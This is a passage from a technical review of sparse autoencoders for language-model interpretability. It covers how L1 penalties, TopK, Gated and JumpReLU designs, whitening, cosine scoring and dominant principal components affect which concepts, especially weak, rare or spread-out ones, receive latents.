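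An optimal dictionary must meet both conditions, but meeting them does not guarantee that a dictionary is optimal. The conditions also apply to an idealised method without an encoder. A standard SAE uses an encoder to compute all the latents' strengths in a single step, which gives the ideal result when the latents' directions are perpendicular but generally not when they overlap.

Overlap also changes the cut-off. If two latents with cosine ρ are both active, each loses λ/(1 + ρ) instead of λ. Each loses two thirds of λ at ρ = 0.5 and 2λ at ρ = −0.5, so a concept that partly opposes another needs a larger magnitude to get a latent. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, without an L1 penalty, in which two concepts point in exactly opposite directions. When their strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, the net signal is 0.2, and the SAE recovers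 0.2 for the first and zero for the second. The paper proves that this problem disappears as concepts become so sparse that two almost never occur together.

### The same problem in the lasso

Finding the best strengths for a fixed dictionary is an old statistical problem. In 1996 Robert Tibshirani proposed the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The penalty shrinks large coefficients and sets small ones to zero, and the lasso's full name, "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", refers to both effects.

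The lasso selects the right variables when two conditions hold. The variables that should be left out must not correlate too strongly with those that belong in the model, which is known as the irrepresentability condition. The true coefficients must also exceed a minimum size, which is λ when the variables are perpendicular and there is no noise.

The minimum is easier to justify in regression than in an SAE. Noisy data produce small coefficients by chance, so a statistician sets λ high enough to remove most of them and accepts losing some real small effects too. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the number of active latents in an SAE is usually a design choice that balances interpretability against reconstruction. The resulting cut-off may be unrelated to the level below which the network's own signals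 become unreliable.

Hui Zou's adaptive lasso, published in 2006, reduces the bias by giving each coefficient its own penalty. It first makes a rough estimate ĥ of every coefficient and then fits the model again with weights

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{|\hat{h}_i|^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

The adaptive penalty shrinks large coefficients very little because it gives them small weights, and it penalizes small coefficients more heavily. In classical theory, genuine small effects still survive because λ decreases as the data grow, so any fixed nonzero coefficient eventually exceeds its cut-off. An SAE with a fixed λ doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose γ = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and a concept of magnitude 10 has a weight of 1. A concept of magnitude 1 then has a weight of about 3.2 and a cut-off of 1.6, so it gets no latent. Under the ordinary penalty, the cut-off would be 0.5 and the concept would have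 one.

Chaudhry and colleagues adapted this method to SAEs and added a small penalty on squared strengths to stabilise training. Their penalty weights depend on a running average of each latent's strength over all tokens, including those where it is inactive, so latents that are rarely active also get a larger penalty. With γ = 0.5, which they used for their largest model, a latent that is active a hundredth as often as another, but equally strong when active, gets ten times the penalty, unless the penalty reaches the method's upper limit.

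They prove that an idealised version finds all the true concepts, assuming each concept's average strength is above some fixed positive value. They call this assumption mild, arguing that variation in a transformer's activations would drown out any concept with an extremely small magnitude, so a concept that affects the output must be reasonably strong. This is plausible for concepts close to zero, but it doesn't show that every influential concept is strong enough to survive a particular λ, and later layers can amplify a weak signal, as in the negation example.

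The experiments mainly concern latents that never become active. In Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, TopK left 13.9% of latents unused when about 32 were active per token, compared with 1.3% for the adaptive method. The adaptive method explained less variance (0.72 versus 0.76). The researchers did not test whether the extra latents represented weak concepts, so the results do not show that the method recovers what an L1 penalty hides.

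### Correcting the strengths

Researchers noticed shrinkage soon after they began training SAEs on language models, and they have proposed several remedies. The table shows what each remedy does in the ideal case to three perpendicular concepts that occur together and each have their own latent. It assumes λ = 0.5 for the L1 and Gated SAEs, and a fixed penalty of 0.25 per active latent for JumpReLU.

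| Method | Magnitude 10 | Magnitude 1 | Magnitude 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| L1 penalty, then rescaling | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Gated SAE | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.4 |

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived the soft-thresholding rule for a single concept and noted that an SAE would completely lose any concept below the cut-off. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with a penalty equivalent to λ ≈ 0.51. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84–89% as long as the original activations. Rescaling is the simplest remedy for this shrinkage.

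They then froze the encoder, gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor, and trained those factors and the decoder without the penalty. This lowered the squared error by 9%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions had increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and the retraining removed 24% of that increase. Because the encoder was frozen, each input still activated the same latents, so the method could not restore a missing concept. When they trained the encoder too, many more latents became active and the SAE lost much of its sparsity.

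These experiments also tested the prediction from soft thresholding that every latent loses the same amount of strength, regardless of how strong or common it is. As predicted, the amount that training added back was almost unrelated to strength (a correlation of −0.08), but more common latents gained more (0.57). An adjustable decoder bias explains a little of this, since it raises the lost strength from λ to λ/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of tokens on which the latent is active. For a latent active on 1% of tokens, the increase is only about 1%, so most of the relationship with frequency has some other cause. The measurements also cover only latents that survived training, so they exclude concepts below the cut-off, which have no latent.

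*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced Gated SAEs, which remove the shrinkage bias during training. They split the encoder into two paths with shared directions, one that detects which latents are active and one that estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the detection path, which must also produce a good reconstruction by itself. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for similar reconstruction quality. Shrinkage essentially disappeared in the models where it was measured.

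Gated SAEs still have this cut-off. For a single concept, the detection path minimises the same loss as an ordinary SAE, so its output is max(c − λ, 0) and the latent activates only if c > λ. But gated SAEs can be better for weak concepts in practice, because a more efficient dictionary may reach a given reconstruction quality with a smaller λ.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also checked how much of the Gated SAE's improvement came from correcting the strengths. They took a standard SAE, froze its directions and retrained only the strength estimates. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. Most of the advantage came from better directions, which suggests that an L1 penalty distorts the directions as well as the strengths.

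Removing the penalty on strengths can make the latents an SAE learns less consistent across training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different random starting points. With the Gated design, only 11% of the 50 most important latents recurred across runs. Adding a penalty on the strengths raised this to 98%, while unexplained variance fell from 15.7% to 14.6% and the average number of active latents rose from 57 to 60.

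JumpReLU replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty μ for each active latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) made this possible in *Jumping Ahead* by approximating the gradients that the jump in the activation function would otherwise block. A latent that exactly reproduces a concept of magnitude c changes the loss from c² to μ, so it lowers the loss only when c exceeds √μ, and above that cut-off it keeps its full strength. With μ = 0.25, the cut-off is 0.5, the same as in the L1 example, but a latent for a concept of magnitude 1 now lowers the loss by 0.75 per occurrence instead of 0.25. JumpReLU therefore removes the bias and makes latents for concepts just above the cut-off more useful for reducing the loss, but latents for concepts below it still don't reduce the loss. Merging concepts also remains attractive, because one active latent adds a smaller penalty than two.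 Anthropic's researchers describe a training setup with JumpReLU in their Transformer Circuits Thread (2025).

P-annealing starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it to one based on each strength raised to the power p, with p falling from 1 towards zero (p is not a frequency here). *Aligned Training* (2026) describes it as a closer approximation to counting active latents. Such a penalty rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, so it hardly affects strong latents but still discourages weak ones. For example, if √f replaces f in the penalty and λ stays at 0.5, a concept of magnitude 10 gets a strength of about 9.92, but the cut-off rises from 0.5 to about 0.94. The same λ is not quite equivalent under the two penalties, but the example shows that less shrinkage does not have to mean a lower cut-off.

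TopK has no sparsity penalty, so it causes no shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) tested this by keeping the decoder fixed and finding the latent strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in SAEs with an L1 penalty but not in TopK SAEs. As with Gated SAEs, correcting the strengths closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test while also fixing which latents were active. The strengths in the L1 SAE rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of its reconstruction gap, while those in the TopK SAE did not change on average.

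TopK also removes the absolute cut-off, but it keeps only the k strongest latents on each input. A latent for a concept of magnitude 0.4 can be active if fewer than k others are stronger. If k or more are stronger, the latent is set to zero, even for a concept of magnitude 1 or 10. The SAE can therefore detect a weak concept when few others are present but miss it when many stronger ones are. This matters only once the SAE has learned a latent for the concept, which, without a sparsity penalty, depends largely on how much the latent would reduce the squared error.

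## How squared-error training favours high-variance directions

Without an L1 penalty there is no cut-off, but representing a strong concept still reduces the loss more than representing a weak one. With λ = 0, the earlier formula for the benefit of a latent becomes p(1 − p)c², the variance of a concept that has magnitude c and appears in a fraction p of inputs. For rare concepts this is about pc², so a concept with a tenth of another's magnitude must occur a hundred times as often to reduce the loss by the same amount.

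### Sharing out a limited number of latents

In the yes-or-no example, an SAE with room for three latents minimises squared error by leaving out forbidden requests, which have the least variance, even though they always decide the answer. It keeps formality and Welsh, which never affect the answer.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe SAE training as a problem of this kind. If the SAE devotes nᵢ latents to concept i, and Lᵢ is the remaining loss when that concept is present, then training minimises

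$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

In this model, each latent serves one concept and different concepts are perpendicular. When all concepts have the same magnitude, the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most frequent concepts. When magnitudes differ and there is no sparsity penalty (λ = 0), the latents should go to the N concepts with the highest pc², where p is a concept's frequency and c is its magnitude.

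Concepts that overlap can share a latent. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) derives the best way to share for an SAE that has fewer latents than concept directions and activates only one latent per input, assuming that the concepts are equally frequent and very sparse. The best dictionary sorts the directions into groups, one for each latent, and each latent points in the direction that captures the most squared strength in its group. If two concepts with magnitudes 10 and 1 are 60 degrees apart and have to share a latent, the latent will point about a quarter of a degree away from the strong concept. If the two concepts are perpendicular, it will point exactly along the strong one and reproduce nothing of the weak one.

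Lee and colleagues also show that, with enough latents, the best dictionary gives each direction its own latent. In this idealised setting, a larger dictionary can therefore recover a weak concept, but not one below the L1 cut-off. However, dictionaries often have fewer usable latents than their nominal size. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the 34 million latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

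TopK also limits how many latents can be active on each input. If the latents' directions are perpendicular, leaving one out increases the squared error by the square of its strength. For example, if three latents have strengths of 10, 5 and 1 and only two can be active, leaving out the weakest adds 1 to the error, while leaving out the next weakest adds 25. Keeping the strongest latents therefore minimises the reconstruction error, regardless of how later layers use them.

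### When one direction holds almost all the variance

The preference for high-variance directions matters most when a single direction has nearly all the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan measured the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, in the middle layers of ten language models. PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

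The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early layers produce these values, which turn the tokens into attention sinks, meaning that later tokens attend to them largely regardless of the text's content.

Variance explained can then look excellent for a poor dictionary. Let w₁ be the share of the variance that lies along PC1, and let U be the fraction of variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained. Errors along PC1 and errors perpendicular to it add up separately, so

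$$U_{total} = w_1\, U_{PC1} + (1 - w_1)\, U_{rest}$$

An SAE reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible. Dividing the rest by 1 − w₁ gives

$$\frac{U_{rest}}{U_{total}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

In the yes-or-no example, formality has 99% of the variance, so the factor is about 100. A dictionary that reproduces only formality leaves 1% of the total variance unexplained, which is 100% of the remainder. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token and found the formula accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models they checked. The table shows four of them.

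| Model | Variance on PC1 | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 Small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explains 99.96% of the variance but misses a third of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). Most of what the model represents about the text lies outside PC1. When the researchers trained linear probes to classify news topics, emotions and the sentiment of reviews, removing PC1 from the activations barely changed accuracy, which was 79–87% depending on the model. Probes given only PC1 scored 38–40%.

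PC1 affects the models' predictions, unlike the dominant concept in the formality example, which has no effect on the answer. Replacing PC1's value with its overall average raised prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4 in Qwen and from 3.9 to 4.7 in GPT-2. In GPT-2, using the average for each token position instead left the loss almost unchanged, so the signal the model uses depends on little besides position. A dictionary should reproduce PC1, but doing so is very little evidence that it reproduces the rest of the activation well.

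Representing PC1 also uses up active latents. On the roughly 2% of Qwen's tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were partly aligned with PC1, leaving about one for everything else. On ordinary tokens, 27 were still partly aligned with it. In GPT-2, only three were partly aligned with PC1 on ordinary tokens, so the loss of latents was mostly confined to a few positions.

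The size of the effect depends on the text, the model and the layer. Delisle and Tan cut their texts to at most 128 tokens, which makes first tokens unusually common. When they evaluated a published SAE for Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance in 128-token passages but 33% in passages of about 2,000 tokens, and the ratio of the two errors fell from 8 to 1.5. Leaving out the first token reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 was dominant in the middle layers but accounted for only 11% of the variance in the last.

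Many published dictionaries avoid most of the problem because their developers rescale each activation or exclude certain tokens. The median ratio was 1.02–1.05 for Llama Scope, Google's Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it was 99 on all tokens, but its developers had removed extreme activations before training. Excluding about 0.8% of tokens from the evaluation brought the ratio close to 1 in the early and middle layers.

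### Removing the dominant direction before training

If v₁ is a unit vector along PC1 and x is an activation with the mean subtracted, then the part of x along PC1 is (v₁ · x)v₁. Delisle and Tan subtract this part, train an SAE on what is left, and add it back to the SAE's reconstruction before passing the sum to the next layer. They call this a bypass. The language model still receives its attention-sink signal, and the SAE no longer needs latents to reproduce it.

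In Qwen-2.5-7B, the bypass reduced the error outside PC1 by 34%. It also reduced the rise in prediction loss caused by replacing the model's activations with reconstructions by 44%. In the other eight models, the error fell by only 0.8–4.9%. The bypass stores one extra number per token, but this explains little of the improvement in Qwen, where an SAE with the bypass and one fewer active latent kept 99% of the gain.

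Better reconstruction did not make individual latents noticeably better at detecting labelled concepts. With the 20 most informative latents, average accuracy on the four classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. If PC1 had been preventing the SAE from learning these concepts, accuracy should have risen more.

The bypass had a much larger effect on which latents appeared important. Researchers often rank latents by how much the prediction loss rises when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents on this ranking had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. A latent is shared, or has a counterpart, if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the other dictionary. In the models where PC1 was most dominant, the bypass raised the share of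 top-50 latents with a counterpart from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.

Together, these unstable latents reproduce PC1. Suppose two latents, each with strength 10, lie 60 degrees from PC1 on opposite sides. Their sum has length 10 and points along PC1, because their perpendicular parts cancel. Setting one latent to zero leaves a squared error of 100, of which 75 is perpendicular to PC1. This worsens the model's prediction because it adds a large perpendicular vector, even though neither latent represents a concept in that direction. In four of the models, removing only the perpendicular parts of the top 50 latents reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

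Some of the problem therefore comes from the measurement. When Delisle and Tan set a GPT-2 latent's strength to another of its usual positive values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 latents recurred even without the bypass. But in Pythia-1.4B, the same change left the figure at 27.5%.

The researchers also tried excluding latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking, without retraining anything. On the indirect-object task, they chose five latents from the top 50 and replaced their strengths with those from a prompt with a different answer. This changed GPT-2's answer as intended in 0.4% of cases with the ordinary ranking and 12% after the exclusion. The useful latents were already in the dictionary, but the ordinary ranking had kept them from being chosen. In the other models, success on this task never exceeded 3.3%.

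### An L1 penalty makes the top latents reproducible

The two latents in the 60-degree example reconstruct PC1 perfectly, and so do two latents at any other angle below 90 degrees. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it does not favour any of these arrangements. Different training runs therefore produce different ones.

An L1 penalty does distinguish them, because a single latent along PC1 needs a strength of 10, while the pair at 60 degrees to PC1 needs a total strength of 20. When each latent in the pair is at an angle θ to PC1, the total is 10/cos θ, which is smallest when both point along PC1.

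Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and trained five SAEs at each setting. The share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active latents fell from 64.0 to 63.5, and the unexplained variance outside PC1 stayed at 13.9%. ReLU SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty had recurrence rates of 95–100% in all eight models tested, while TopK SAEs had rates of 10% or less in five of them.

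This is evidence that the L1 penalty is not purely harmful, but the penalty did not simplify the dictionary in the way the calculation suggests. No single aligned latent replaced the latents partly aligned with PC1. Their number rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, though they became much more consistent from run to run. Starting training with one latent along PC1 and no penalty nearly eliminated them, but it raised the recurrence rate to 68% and made the reconstruction outside PC1 worse.

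The Pythia-1.4B results, from two training runs at each setting, show the effect of increasing the penalty. The coefficients are on the paper's own scale.

| L1 coefficient | Top-50 latents shared | Active latents | Unexplained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 64.0 | 22.8% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 62.9 | 22.7% |
| 1 | 98% | 62.3 | 23.4% |
| 3 | 100% | 49.7 | 27.3% |
| 10 | 98% | 8.4 | 53.5% |

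A light penalty brings almost all of the improvement with no visible downside. A dictionary trained with a heavy penalty is just as reproducible but leaves more than half of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, so a high recurrence rate does not mean that a dictionary covers the model's concepts. None of these experiments tested whether the dictionaries still had latents for weak concepts. The safe range of penalties also depends on the training setup. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, a typical dictionary trained with the coefficient that had worked best in the first experiment had 53 usable latents and explained none of the variance outside PC1.

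### Long activations and the cosine score

PC1 is an extreme case of a general mismatch between an activation's length and its effect on the model. Most modern language models apply RMSNorm to the residual stream activation before passing it to each attention or MLP layer. RMSNorm divides the activation by its length, up to a constant, and then rescales each coordinate by a fixed amount. Doubling an activation therefore leaves the layer's input unchanged, but it quadruples the activation's squared length and doubles its inner product with any direction.

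An SAE's encoder uses that inner product to decide which latents are active:

$$w_i \cdot x = \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert \cos(w_i, x)$$

Suppose wᵢ has length 1. An activation of length 400 with a cosine of 0.2 scores 80, while one of length 60 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 54. If both are in the same batch, BatchTopK would keep the first over the second, although the second matches the direction of wᵢ far better.

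Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replace the inner product with a score in which training determines how much length counts:

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\, \lVert x \rVert^{a} \cos(w_i, x) + b_i$$

Here x is the activation minus the decoder bias. At a = 0 the score depends only on direction, and at a = 1 it is an inner product again. A plain cosine with no adjustable scale failed badly in an early test because the latents' strengths were too small to rebuild activations of realistic length. When training could adjust the exponent a, starting from zero, it reached about 0.26. With that value, the two activations above score 0.95 and 2.6 before applying the constants, so the better match scores higher. In a second version, each latent has its own exponent. These exponents averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5.

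The main experiment used the residual stream of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents and 500 million training tokens. The standard and cosine SAEs each explained 77% of the variance. The researchers then found the single latent that best predicted each labelled concept in eight datasets. Average accuracy was 0.667 for the standard SAE, 0.808 for the cosine SAE with a shared exponent and 0.813 with separate exponents. The largest gains were in detecting natural languages and programming languages, but the advantage was still 9 percentage points without those two tasks.

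The standard SAE did better only on sentiment, by 3.5 points. Naihin and Stambler suggest that an activation's length carries some information about sentiment. The advantage over the standard SAE was also smaller in Gemma-2-2B, at 3.4 points, and it disappeared in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the average of the coordinates.

To find out where the gain came from, Naihin and Stambler matched 8,661 pairs of latents, one from each dictionary, that had similar directions and were active on the same tokens. When each SAE could use only its matched latents, the gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0, so about 87% of it came from latents without a counterpart. The standard SAE had 55,789 such latents, and 86% of their activity fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. They conclude that the standard SAE fills most of its dictionary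 with detectors of activation length and never learns many of the concepts that the cosine SAE learns.

Another of their experiments complicates that conclusion. They changed only the score used to read trained dictionaries, leaving the weights alone, and probing accuracy moved to match the new score. If a standard dictionary detects concepts well when read with a cosine score, it must already contain many of the relevant directions. Its poor detection under the standard score would then be due more to the score than to training having failed to find those directions. The unmatched latents may not be wasted either, since a language model judged about 20% of latents interpretable in both kinds of dictionary.

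It is also unclear whether the squared error is the cause. Long activations produce larger gradients in a standard SAE, but reweighting the loss to equalise the gradients closed only 2–7% of the gap. The researchers attribute most of the effect to how the score selects latents. The effect is not specific to BatchTopK, because the cosine score also gained 5–7 points with ordinary TopK, which selects latents separately for each token. In ordinary TopK, the activation's length multiplies every inner product equally and can change the ranking only through the encoder's biases.

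Cosine scoring helps with concepts that appear in activations of small magnitude, but it does little for a concept that is weaker than others in the same activation. If an activation consists of a concept of magnitude 10 and a perpendicular one of magnitude 1, its cosines with the two directions are 0.995 and 0.0995, which is still a ten-to-one ratio. The missing subject names in GPT-2 and the negation example both involve a weaker concept alongside a stronger one, so cosine scoring doesn't correct the imbalance in either case.

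### Whitening

Whitening evens out differences between directions rather than between tokens. It subtracts the mean activation, rotates the space so that its axes are the principal components, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1. In the yes-or-no example, formality has a magnitude of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, while negation has a magnitude of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so both have a magnitude of 2 after whitening.

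*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The accuracy of the best single latent rose from 0.757 to 0.812 in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and from 0.754 to 0.809 in TopK SAEs. Variance explained fell from 0.813 to 0.772 in the ReLU SAEs and from 0.837 to 0.794 in the TopK SAEs. The ReLU SAEs also improved on two tests that remove selected latents and measure how precisely this affects a chosen concept, while the TopK SAEs did not change significantly on either. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that TopK gains less because its fixed limit on active latents discards weaker activations that still carry information.

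This version of whitening only partly equalises weak and strong concepts, because it applies the L1 penalty to the whitened strengths but reverses the whitening before measuring the squared error. Reproducing formality still reduces the error by 100 per occurrence, and reproducing negation reduces it by 1. Formality's total strength, however, falls from 10 to 2, while negation's rises from 1 to 2. The error reduction per unit of strength therefore rises from 10 to 50 for formality and falls from 1 to 0.5 for negation, which makes the trade-off less favourable to the weak concept in a ReLU SAE.

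The gains in probing must therefore have another source, at least for ReLU SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt argue that whitening makes the training problem easier. They simulated two concepts with overlapping directions and evaluated every possible pair of latent directions. The sparsest pair initially differed from the pair that best matched the concepts, but whitening made them nearly the same, so training for sparsity also led towards the right directions.

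Measuring the error in the whitened space as well would give formality and negation equal weight, but it would give the same weight to directions that contain only noise, because low variance alone doesn't distinguish a weak concept from noise. The researchers suspect that even when the error is measured in the original space, noise directions take up some of the dictionary and account for part of the loss in reconstruction.

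Delisle and Tan compared a moderated form of whitening with their bypass on Qwen-2.5-7B. Whitening lowered the error outside PC1 by 39% and the bypass lowered it by 38%, but whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value, while the bypass reduced it. When one known direction causes most of the imbalance, removing it lowers the error in the other directions nearly as much as whitening does, without worsening the reconstruction of PC1.

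### How often a concept must occur

How often a concept occurs also affects the squared error, but its effect calls for a different remedy. Templeton and colleagues measured this effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They chose 100–200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt naming it and looked at the five strongest latents on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any of the explanations was specifically about the concept.

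A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept if the concept's frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. Excluding dead latents, the three dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million in use, so their thresholds were slightly below one occurrence per that many tokens. Each dictionary's threshold was similar for all four categories. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use.

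This fits the prediction by Michaud and colleagues that an SAE learns concepts in order of frequency when their magnitudes are equal, but it does not test what happens when magnitudes differ. If value depends on pc², a concept with a tenth of the usual magnitude would have to occur a hundred times as often to be learned. In the largest dictionary, its frequency threshold would be about one in 120,000 tokens instead of one in 12 million, and the L1 penalty used in training would raise it further. Nobody appears to have checked this by measuring both the frequency and magnitude of the same concepts.

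Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. The dictionary may still have represented the missing boroughs through combinations of latents, just as latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The frequency measurements are approximate because they came from text searches that could confuse the element lead with the verb. Since the SAE's training text closely resembled the model's own, the results don't show whether a concept was too rare for the SAE to learn or too rare for the model to represent clearly.

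Widening a dictionary may bring in fewer rare concepts than this rule suggests. A concept that varies continuously, such as the day of the year, may occupy a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into smaller arcs. If such a concept is common, dividing it more finely can lower the loss more than adding a first latent for a rare concept. The SAEs for GPT-2 similarly used ten or more latents for the order of two names.

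In the mathematical version, the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept with n latents is proportional to n^−β. When β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that receive any latent grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents would cover only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single very common concept of this type, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured α or β for a language model's concepts. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss. If real concepts vary in strength in the same way, most of the extra latents would be left for rarer concepts.

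## Concepts lost because they are spread out, nested or correlated

A concept can lack a latent of its own without being weak. It may be spread thinly over many directions, occur only alongside a broader concept, or be correlated with a concept that already has a latent. All of these can look like occlusion, because a linear probe finds the concept in the activations but no latent matches it. But they need different remedies, and a change that helps with one can make another worse.

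### A behaviour spread over many directions

In the yes-or-no example, negation always adds the same vector to the activation. A behaviour such as reasoning through a problem may be less uniform, since two pieces of reasoning can differ in wording, subject and order of steps. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, model such a behaviour as the sum of two parts. One is a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which has length a and always points in the same direction v₁. The other varies from one instance to the next over m further directions:

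$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; \tfrac{1}{m} I_m\big)$$

The random vector g has the same variance in each of the m directions and an average squared length of 1. The varying part therefore has an average squared length, or energy, of b² for any m.

To isolate the effect of the penalty, the researchers assume a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each direction and all the directions perpendicular. They also allow negative strengths, for which a real SAE would need a second latent in the opposite direction. Soft thresholding then applies to each direction separately. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ. The varying part has a typical size of only b/√m in any one direction, so as m grows, less of it exceeds the cut-off. The λ in their paper is twice the λ defined earlier. With the earlier definition, their theorem is

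$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recovered energy}] \;\le\; b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{b}$$

where the recovered energy is the squared length of the reconstruction along the m directions. The table shows the result for λ = 0.1 and b = 1. The last column uses an exact formula from the proof, which gives much lower values than the bound.

| Directions | Typical size in each | Bound on recovered energy | Exact value |
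|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | above 1 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

A cue with the same energy would keep 0.81. With 100 directions, about 32 exceed the cut-off on a typical input, but with 900, only two or three do.

The SAE can lose nearly all of the varying part even when that part is much stronger than the cue. If the varying part has length 2 and covers 900 directions, while the cue has length 0.5, the SAE recovers less than 5% of the varying part's energy and 64% of the cue's.

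Similarly, if TopK keeps k latents, it recovers at most a fraction (k/m)(2 ln 2m + 2) of the varying part's energy. For k = 32 and m = 900, this bound is 60%, and the actual share is about 22%. The latents that capture this share also change from one input to the next, so none of them tracks the behaviour.

The theorem depends on the variation having no structure. If reasoning came in a few common forms, an SAE could learn a latent for each form, and the L1 penalty would favour these merged latents. The theorem would also hold if the varying part were noise that later layers ignored. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

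### Testing latents that seem to detect reasoning

The experiments covered 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method, across six language models. For each configuration, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each at most 64 tokens long. The reasoning passages were either worked solutions to mathematics problems or reasoned answers to general questions. They recorded each latent's strongest activation in each passage and selected up to 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two sets. Other researchers have used this kind of comparison to identify "reasoning features".

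They then found the words that activated each latent most strongly and inserted a few of them, usually three single tokens, into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this and kept the one with the largest effect. The insertion significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the latents in the 14 main configurations, and 43–96% across all 22.

These percentages include effects as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. Only 23–66% of latents in the main configurations showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations), and no more than 8% did in the two older Gemma 2 models. In one configuration of Gemma-3-12B, the insertion raised the mean strength from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so much of the apparent match comes from a minority of very active latents.

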